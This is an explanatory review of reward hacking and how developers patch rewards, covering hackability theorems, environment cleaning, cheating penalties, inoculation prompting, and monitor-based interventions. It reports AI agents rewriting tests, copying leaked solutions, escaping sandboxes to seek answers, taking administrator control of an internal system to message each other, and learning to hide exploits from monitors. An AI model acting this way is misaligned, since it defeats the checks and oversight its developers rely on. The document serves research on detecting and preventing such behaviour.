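SocioHack is also about simulated rules, not rewards learned from human preferences. Its policy reads every patch in its prompt and can look for gaps in the wording. In ordinary RLHF, the policy never sees the reward model and learns about a patch only from the scores it gets, which should make it slower to find gaps. Reward models learn from examples, so a new comparison can change the scores of answers that nobody has labelled, which a written rule can't do by itself.

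### Why no patch can be the last one

Skalse's theorem on unhackable rewards puts a limit on what any series of patches can achieve. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises it but lowers the true reward:

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. When policies can act at random, such a pair always exists unless one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The only other exception is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a developer who had one would have nothing to patch.

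A small example shows why randomness matters so much. Suppose a question has three possible answers.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 6 | 1 |
| Precise | 10 | 10 |

The proxy ranks individual answers correctly but can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that is precise half the time and wrong half the time averages 5 on both rewards, while one that is always vague averages 6 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Training that replaces the first policy with the second raises the proxy reward by one point and lowers the true reward by four. A policy that is always precise would score higher on both, but it may not be possible on hard questions.

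A reward has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right, as well as their order. Expected reward is an average weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, so two rewards that rank the answers identically but have different relative gaps will rank some mixtures of those answers differently.

The theorem still holds when restricted to policies whose proxy score is close to the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. It applies to any set that contains a policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. Limiting KL divergence from the starting model also leaves such a set, so it can reduce the damage but can't make the proxy unhackable.

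The result changes when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. In the table above, if the policy must always give the same type of answer, only three policies are possible, and both rewards rank them in the same order. The theorem also applies when a developer uses the proxy only to choose among a dozen saved versions of a model, though the developer would still have to find an unhackable proxy.

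"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" includes an example in which a patch works. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner adds the bedroom to the reward, no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, because an unhackable reward can omit something the owner values. The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.

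Patching may still help, because the theorem concerns only whether a harmful change of policy exists, not whether training would make it or how much true reward would be lost. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* calls it clearly too restrictive. The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the policy would never find the behaviour that the proxy misjudges, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring conflicts that lose less than some small amount of true reward. A series of patches could meet that weaker standard and converge, with fewer and smaller exploits each time, without ever reaching an unhackable reward.

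### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) estimates the harm from an incomplete reward in a simplified world. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every attribute at once. If it optimises until nothing changes any more, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by shifting resources from it to an attribute in the reward, so it would not have finished optimising.

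Suppose an assistant has 12 lines per answer to divide among instructions, reasons and warnings. The value of each part is the square root of the number of lines it gets, so the first line of warnings is worth 1 and the fourth adds only 0.27. The total value is highest, at 6, when each part gets four lines, which is how the starting model writes.

The developer first rewards only instructions. After noticing that the reasons have gotten worse, they patch the reward to count both and train again from the starting model. Short training can move only four lines, taken equally from whatever the reward omits, while long training can move any number.

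| Reward counts | Training | Instructions | Reasons | Warnings | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Instructions | Short | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| Instructions and reasons | Short | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Instructions | Long | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Instructions and reasons | Long | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |

With short training, the patch makes the answers worse. Before the patch, instructions and reasons each gained or lost lines, while warnings kept two. After it, warnings are the only part the reward omits, so training takes all four lines from them. The developer, who is watching instructions and reasons, sees their combined value rise from 4.24 to 4.90 and has good reason to think the patch worked. With long training, the same patch improves the answers, because the old reward had already removed all the warnings and reasons, but it doesn't bring the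 warnings back.

Whether further patches would fix the problem depends on how bad the omitted attribute can get. With 50 attributes like these and 200 lines to divide among them, rewarding one attribute gives a true value of about 14 out of 100, while rewarding 49 gives 99. The last attribute still falls to zero, but it can't fall further, so each patch reduces how much value can still be lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the harsher case, in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. For example, an answer without warnings may lead someone to mix two dangerous chemicals, and that loss can outweigh all the gains in other attributes. Roughly, the theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any fixed,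 incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any chosen level. A better algorithm doesn't prevent this, and neither does choosing different attributes, as long as at least one is missing.

### Changing the reward in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the reward while the robot works can prevent the loss that a fixed reward causes, but only under certain conditions. In the worst case, the robot sacrifices a huge amount of an attribute the reward omits for a tiny gain in reward, and the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use elsewhere.

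The person then rewards the attributes where a little more of the budget would currently add the most value. Every step improves the true value as long as the robot moves only a short way before the next update. In the 12-line example, an answer with nine lines of instructions, one of reasons and two of warnings is worth 5.41. Reasons are the scarcest part, so the developer rewards those. If training moves half a line from warnings to reasons, the value rises to 5.45. If it moves a whole line, the value returns to 5.41, and moving more would make the answer worse than it was at the start.

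The method guarantees improvement but not the best result. For that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to leave the unrewarded attributes unchanged. Each update then rewards the scarcest attribute and the most plentiful one. Starting from the same answer, the developer first rewards reasons and instructions, which brings both to 5 while warnings stay at 2. The next update rewards warnings and instructions, which brings both to 3.5 while reasons stay at 5. The value rises from 5.41 to 5.89 and then 5.98, and further updates bring it as close to 6 as the developer likes.

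The KL penalty works somewhat like a crude way to hold the other attributes fixed, but a policy can drop a line of warnings from every answer and still stay fairly close to the reference policy.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that can't cover every situation. People often write such contracts knowingly, expecting to renegotiate once they have more information. On this view, a specification that needs revising hasn't failed if its designers planned for the revisions and can still make them. Yudkowsky's story goes wrong at the end because the programmers lose that ability, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot doesn't interfere with updates.

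### When each argument applies

Whether an exploit moves or disappears depends first on whether the reward still contains what made the exploit score well. When OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward, every creature word lost its advantage at once, so training could not shift from one rewarded creature word to another. SocioHack did not test this kind of change, and its results are strong evidence only about adding exceptions to an unchanged goal.

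A developer can't delete the source when the same signal also teaches the policy something useful, as user approval does. The developer then needs a patch that covers the whole category, which is harder for flattery than for padding. In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to compressing many qualities into one number, which can give very different answers the same score. A patch that separates two such answers may leave many other pairs tied.

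Under the omitted-attributes theorem, updating the reward works if the developer notices which quality is becoming scarce before training has used up much of it. A team that checks every few hundred steps and reads answers for qualities it isn't rewarding is closer to meeting this condition than one that trains to the end and then looks at its usual metrics. PBRR's regret bound assumes that the designer already knows every feature that matters, so the problem doesn't arise. The results on repeated retraining concern whether the reward model stops changing, which it can do while an attribute is still missing.

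More capable policies make all of this harder. They can find more strategies, so a patch that held for one model may fail for its successor, and they change more between checks. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running creature that scored far better after researchers improved its training without changing its reward. It had learned to cartwheel, and it cartwheeled so well that it broke the simulator. A series of patches may therefore converge for a given policy and amount of training, but have to start again with the next model.

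## How are loopholes repaired in automatically graded tasks?

In a coding task, a developer can sometimes close a loophole by changing a file permission. If a policy earns its reward by rewriting the tests that check its program, making the test file read-only stops that policy and later models from doing so, unless they can get around the permission. This repair doesn't require people to compare answers or a network to learn what people mean by a good program.

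This kind of repair is possible because the grader is usually a program, not a model of human taste. A wrong score therefore comes from something a developer can inspect, such as a test that misses a requirement, a file that contains the answer, or a network connection that gives access to such a file. More preference data would probably not help much. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or interfering with the set-up of their tasks. It found that the models knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

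Loopholes are hard to repair when an agent can run code, because it can change much of its environment. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that this creates many unintended ways to solve a task, and mentions models that searched the internet for a benchmark's answers. Exploits also earn more reward here than in ordinary RLHF. A program that gets past the tests earns the full reward however bad it is, while a biased reward model may add a point to a padded answer. Released models still exploit their tasks at widely different rates, from 0.8% to 62.8% in the tests that Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes.

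### Cleaning the environment

The Chinese company Xiaomi describes such repairs in detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a pair of large open models. Coding makes up 68% of the models' reinforcement learning tasks. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a bug report and an old copy of an open-source project, and earns its reward if its changes pass the project's tests.

Because the projects are public, somebody has usually fixed the bug already. Xiaomi's agents learned to look for that fix. In one case the task was to repair pytest, a Python testing tool, and the agent installed a later release and read the corrected source code. Xiaomi calls this solution leakage. The resulting patch may be good, but Xiaomi wanted to train agents to work out a fix from a bug report, and tests that examine only the patch can't show whether the agent did that.

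The team therefore deletes build logs, grader outputs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution, and clears the caches. It cuts each project's version history at the point where the task begins and blocks the network routes to later versions. The prompt also tells the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

A separate "hack agent" then attacks the cleaned environments. It tries the exploits the team already knows and searches for new ones, much as EleutherAI's models searched faulty graders for exploits before training. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had never seen in training. The team kept cleaning the environments and rerunning the agent, which exposed more weaknesses, until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

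Unlike the series of patches in SocioHack, this one ended, probably because deleting a leaked solution defeats every plan that depends on that copy. But the end point depends on how well the hack agent searches, and a policy that improves during training may find loopholes that the agent could not.

Xiaomi audits its agents' attempts during training. If its grader, itself a language-model agent, confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the attempt's reward becomes zero. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and that four attempts succeed honestly, four succeed with a leaked answer and eight fail. Without the correction, the average is 0.5, so each attempt that used a leaked answer scores 0.5 above it and is reinforced. With the correction,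 the average falls to 0.25. The attempts that used a leaked answer are then 0.25 below the average, and the honest successes are 0.75 above it instead of 0.5.

Tests can also be wrong without any leak. Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then works out what a correct solution needs and compares its own verdicts on the attempts with the rewards. A passing solution that looks wrong suggests that the tests miss something, while a failing solution that looks right suggests that they require something the task didn't mention. Xiaomi also replaced the usual grader for tasks that involve reproducing a known software fault. The old grader accepted any input that crashed the faulty version of a program but not the corrected version, so it rejected right answers when the correction was incomplete. The new one checks that the crash is of the right type and happens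 in the right place.

The last measure changes the policy rather than the environment. Xiaomi took cases of cheating from early experiments, had the model revise the faulty step and continue properly, and added the results to the training data used before reinforcement learning. The company found that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

With the whole procedure in place, the share of attempts with confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so up to 500 per step could still have been confirmed hacks. The figure also leaves out any hacks the grader didn't confirm. Xiaomi did not train a comparison model without the defences, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Cleaning probably prevented most of the hacking, since an agent can't copy a solution it can't reach, but this is an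 inference.

Xiaomi ran a smaller comparison of training with and without online grading, which also ranks successful attempts by quality. Policies trained without it increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed its own checks or changed settings to suit the evaluation, while policies trained with it tended to write smaller and more precise patches. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

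### When cheating and failing score the same

Setting the reward of a detected cheat to zero penalizes it no more than an honest failure, which also earns zero. In the example above, both ended up 0.25 below the average. Critics have reportedly found the same feature in the scoring of a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026.

The test used ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI had deliberately lowered its models' guardrails for the test. The models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers.

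Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who also worked on Booth's study of trial-and-error reward design, examined the scoring with two co-authors. The Romanian news site Financiarul, relaying a *Fortune* article, reports that an agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this is probably one reason the agents behaved as they did.

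The incentive is easy to work out. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let $q$ be the chance that a cheat escapes detection. An agent that can't solve the problem gets 0 if it admits this. If a detected cheat also gets 0, cheating is worth $q$ on average, so it pays at any chance of escape, even 1%. If detection instead costs $P$ points, cheating pays only when

$$q - P(1-q) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{P}{1+P}$$

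With a penalty of 4, cheating gains points on average only if the chance of escaping the penalty is above 80%. At 70%, it would lose half a point. The penalty has to be for the exploit itself, unlike SocioHack's deductions, which a careful exploit could avoid.

The developer could also give some credit for admitting failure. With a credit of 0.25 and no penalty for cheating, an agent that can't solve a problem gets more expected reward from cheating only if its chance of going undetected is above 25%. But the agent would then also get more expected reward by giving up on any problem it has less than a 25% chance of solving, and those are often the problems a developer most wants it to practise.

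Penalties also reduce the average reward for honest successes if the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of them. With a penalty of 4, an honest success earns $(1-f) - 4f = 1 - 5f$ on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5% it earns 0.75, and at 20% it earns nothing.

Both problems occur in practice. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating in code generation, describes a case where a successful cheat still received a reward of 0.56 after the penalty, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. Cheating was therefore still the best option on problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests. In the same comparison, an alternative penalty based on a self-report score took an average of 0.6 points from honest successes, while the *HACKTRACE* penalty took almost nothing from them. A developer can set the penalty above the break-even point, but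 it also makes sense to remove the impossible problems, and Xiaomi's audit of overly strict tests helps with this.

A weakness in Knox's explanation is that OpenAI's test was an evaluation, so its scores came after training and can't have taught the agents anything. The explanation works only if the agents already had the incentive, either from training with similar scoring or from guessing how the evaluators would score them. An experiment on OpenAI's alignment blog gives some support to the second possibility. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. Some described rewards for finishing a blocked task by secretly breaking a rule, and others for honestly admitting failure. The model's honesty in later tests depended on which of these it expected the grader to reward.

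The agents also seem to have wrongly assumed that the grader would check how they solved the task. ExploitGym's designers had expected models to look for shortcuts and built a way to detect them. But according to an incident report quoted in the newsletter EHO Musings, OpenAI's internal version of the grader "didn't check whether the proper solution was used". The agents went to great lengths to pass this nonexistent check, and their scores did not improve. Better scoring might have made honest failure more attractive, but it would not have fixed the vulnerability in the sandbox.

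### Training while the loophole stays open

Developers will sometimes train on an environment with a loophole they haven't found or can't close in time. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to limit the damage. Each task asks the model to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 2, 3 and 7 to make 13 (2 × 3 + 7). The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can pass by changing the target or by making the test accept anything. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the original problem, which a few lines of code can check exactly.

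The obvious repair is for the grader to keep its own copies of the problem and the test. Khalifa and colleagues recommend read-only tests, but they left this loophole open to study it.

Of eight small models trained directly on these tasks, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the training, but first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this preparation, several of the models that had not cheated before learned to do so. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated more than 96% of the time in its final evaluation. The models picked up cheating from the o4-mini solutions, and the filter did not prevent this because it used the same faulty test as the reward.

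The researchers tried their remedies on this worst case.

| Measure | Cheating | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalty for each detected cheat | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
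| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Falls early, then partly recovers |

The penalties reduced the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and larger penalties worked faster. Even with the largest penalty, a successful cheat earned more than a failure, so by the calculation above the model should still have cheated whenever it was stuck. The penalties probably worked because these problems are fairly easy. Under the largest penalty, a policy that can honestly solve more than a quarter of the problems earns more on average by always trying honestly than by always cheating, although cheating is still better on the problems it can't solve. Under the smallest penalty, it would need to solve more than three quarters.

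The model also cheated less on other coding problems as the penalty increased. Its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on a set of problems from the programming site LeetCode.

Cleaning the data gave the best result, and the developer has to do it only once. But it requires an exact check of every stored solution, and many real tasks have no such check. A penalty requires only a way to detect cheating, which is simple here because every cheat changes a file that an honest solution leaves alone. Clean data would also not have protected the two models that learned to cheat without any examples, so a developer who is able to use both measures has good reason to do so.

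### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with an instruction that describes the loophole and permits the model to exploit it, then removes the instruction before using the model. The developer hopes the model will associate cheating with the instruction rather than with the task.

In *Countdown-Code*, this worked to the extent that the models cheated on nearly every problem with the instruction and hardly ever without it. But they solved fewer problems than models trained with penalties. One likely reason is that a model that nearly always overrides the test gets little practice in arithmetic.

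Inoculation looks much better in Anthropic's experiments from November 2025, because they measured how a model trained in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training behaved elsewhere. Once the model had learned to exploit the environments, it scored worse on all six measures of misaligned behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues mention cooperation with malicious users and sabotage of safety-related code among the results. When the prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them but misbehaved much less elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it is rewarded for breaking rules, but not when it has permission to use the exploits.

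Anthropic measured whether bad behavior learned in one setting spreads to others, while *Countdown-Code* measured whether the model still learns to do the task. A developer could find that inoculation prevents the spread and still end up with a model that is mediocre at programming. Inoculation does not repair the loophole, because the faulty test still rewards cheats and the instruction only changes what the model learns from them.

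The size of the problem inoculation is meant to solve is also uncertain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the Anthropic experiments with open models and tools. The models consistently learned to exploit their tasks, but only some of the tests then showed severe misbehaviour. Anthropic has since found more evidence that misbehaviour spreads beyond the training tasks. According to Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), the company trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes in August 2026, and in simulated cybersecurity tests the model escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials.

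### Why policies return to cheating

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied when a policy starts using an exploit. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests but did not suggest doing so. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests.

From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their new tests still contained checks that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, the models mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems. They were not good enough at this to get much reward, and after about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully.

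The models seem to have returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from proper solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never returned to cheating, though the weaker Llama model did. With a limit on how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Developers should therefore be careful about declaring an exploit gone when it disappears early in training.

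The remedy Wu and Tang propose relies on the policy's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming, and averaged the difference in activity between the two versions. This gives a direction that represents shortcuts, much as Fein and colleagues found one for wordiness. Each attempt gets a score for how far its activity points that way. If the score is $z$ standard deviations above the average for attempts at the same problem, the reward $r$ becomes

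$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Attempts at or below the average keep their reward.

The final model still cheated 84.0% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, but only 24.9% with $\alpha = 2$. The incentives may explain this abrupt change. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points. If its score is one standard deviation above average, it is left with 0.94 points when $\alpha = 1$ and −1.6 when $\alpha = 2$. An honest program that compiles but fails gets 0.5 points, which is less than the cheat gets in the first case and more than it gets in the second.

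Taken literally, the formula with $\alpha = 2$ also removes the whole reward from an honest solution that scores only slightly above average. This seems to have done little harm. In an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the test problems when Wu and Tang applied the formula and 15.2% when they did not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini cheats | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B cheats | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
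|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole open, shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Loophole open, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Loophole open, penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

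The researchers measured cheating when the models could rewrite the tests, and problem-solving when the tests were locked. The penalty from the shortcut direction did better than the judge on both measures. It also reduced cheating in two newer Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%. Models trained without the loophole (last row) rarely cheated even when they later had the chance, and they solved more problems than any of the models trained with it. This result matters more to a developer who can choose to train without the loophole. Wu and Tang say that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than their method.

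### Monitors that work and monitors that don't

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested remedies of this kind more widely in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where it could rewrite the tests, and ran each experiment ten times. Their monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activity.

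When the only repair was to penalise whatever the monitor flagged, most runs still ended in cheating. Such penalties can teach a policy to hide its exploits.

To separate this effect from ordinary mistakes, the researchers simulated monitors that had access to the correct answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. A policy can't learn to exploit these errors because they have no pattern. With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, a successful cheat is worth $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success is worth $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$, so it earns more points than cheating. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn more with any monitor less than about 82% accurate.

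Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a monitor. Four language models were similarly good judges in such a test, but the more capable ones tended to work better in training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

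Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, while very heavy ones mainly taught the policy about the monitor. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs at the highest strength ended up giving only incorrect answers. For probes, the researchers recommend dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, which teaches the policy less about the monitor.

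Easier problems also reduced cheating here. Every unmonitored run ended in cheating when the starting model could solve about 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could solve 49%, and the cheating began 70 steps later on average. Together with Wu and Tang's results, this makes a fairly good case for starting with problems that the policy can solve, which takes little effort, whatever else the developer does.

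Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two environments where the loophole is not a file. In one, the policy answers medical questions and gets half the normal reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by adding invented facts. The researchers used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and let the monitors flag more answers, accepting more false alarms.

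In the medical environment, the improved judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and did not reduce accuracy. The improved probe cut sycophancy by 22.4 points but reduced performance by 1.2 points. For biographies, the judge cut the hallucination rate by 86.2 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe detected 68% of hallucinated answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy later wrote.

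The researchers nevertheless conclude that no method stopped the exploits completely without reducing performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful environment design. The medical results come close to an exception, but they involve one small model and a loophole the researchers planted themselves. That loophole simulates a judge that prefers answers the patient will like. Removing a judge's preference for agreement requires the slower methods used for reward models, because developers can't lock it as they can a test file.

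## How can a developer tell whether a repair has held?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how, for more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited an internal system for managing software. The agents first used the system to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the agents' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system.

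A count of known exploits can fall to zero even when the repair has failed. The policy may have changed the exploit just enough to escape the detector, or it may behave well only where the developer checks. When Anthropic applied RLHF to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the model seemed well aligned in chat but stayed misaligned in programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The policy may also have stopped only temporarily. The small models in Wu and Tang's study stopped rewriting tests for about 15 steps, then resumed.

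### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer draws 100 independent answers from the repaired policy and finds no exploits. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

A policy that exploits its reward in almost 3% of answers still has a one in 20 chance of showing no exploits in 100 trials. A developer who sees 100 clean trials can therefore rule out only higher rates at 95% confidence. With $n$ clean trials, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

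| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Exploits at that rate in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column matters because reinforcement learning can use millions of samples. Xiaomi's runs had about 25,000 attempts per step, so a 3% rate would give the training algorithm about 750 exploits to reinforce at each step.

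A rare exploit becomes more common with training if it earns more reward than other answers. A policy that uses an exploit in one of every 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of passing the 100-answer test. If the exploit earns one point more than anything else the policy does, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the exploit's odds by about 22,000. The policy would then use it in 69% of answers. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but the example shows that testing the current policy reveals little about how it will behave after more training on the same reward.

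The 3% figure also assumes that the trials are independent and that the detector misses nothing. If the policy always does the same thing on a given prompt, a hundred answers to the same ten prompts count as only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained to spot invented biographical facts caught only about 30% of the hallucinated answers the policy later wrote. With a detector that weak, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

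Anthropic also acknowledges, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise. Records of actual use provide much larger samples. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A test would need about 30,000 trials without a workaround to establish a rate that low. The monitoring figure still depends on how many cases the monitor misses.

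### Training a new policy on the repaired reward

To test the revised reward specification, the developer has to train on it again, starting from a model that never learned the exploit, because samples from one policy only show how that policy behaves.

The training data also have to be free of the exploit, because a model can learn an exploit by imitation, as the *Countdown-Code* models did and GPT-5.5 probably did with its goblins. If the exploit reappears after training on contaminated data, the developer can't tell whether the reward or the data caused it.

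The new run should be at least as long as the one planned for release. In the CHERRL experiments, policies took more than 450 steps to start praising their own answers, so a 300-step check would have missed an obvious loophole in the reward. The insulin reward that PBRR had repaired also held up at first, then failed under longer training.

Training runs are samples too, so even if three runs with different random seeds all finish without an exploit, the share of runs that would end in one could still be as high as 63%. Ten such runs lower the limit to 26%. Few developers can afford ten full runs of a large model, so it makes sense to test the reward under harsher conditions than it will face in the real run. They could weaken the KL penalty or tell the policy to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did.

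### Exploits left out of the repair

A developer who knows 20 kinds of exploit can build the repair with 15 of them and save the other five for the test. Holding back whole kinds rather than examples of each kind is important because a reward model that has learned to reject one padded answer will probably reject the next one too.

The test should also include tasks harder than those used in the repair. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that use software tools and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. Some tasks stand alone, and others are chained together to imitate longer work. Rogero highlights the finding that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. This fits what Wu and Tang saw in training.

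While Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1, some computer-use environments unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related cheating spread to environments the model had not trained on. Anthropic audited every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future runs. It would have underestimated the problem if it had checked only the faulty environments and not those kept out of training.

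Withheld exploits no longer provide an independent test once a developer has failed it and revised the reward in response, because the developer has then trained on them, at least indirectly. An automated search could supply new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for such flaws in benchmarks. A similar search of the developer's own test would also be worthwhile, because a model can exploit flaws in that test too.

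### A second measure of quality

A repair can remove an exploit but still make the answers worse, so the developer also needs a measure of quality that played no part in the repair. In simulations, a gold reward model provides this measure. Outside them, the developer needs human ratings, hidden tests or a different judge.

Hidden tests may add less than expected for programming tasks, even though they seem the most objective choice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. It compared hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited files, and verified all three against human review. The judges were very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests improved on them only minimally.

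Hidden tests also can't catch a correct solution that an agent has copied. Rogero cites an audit by the coding tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. To catch this, a person or a model has to review how the agent reached its solution. If that model also helped compute the reward, its verdict isn't independent.

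### From one model to the next

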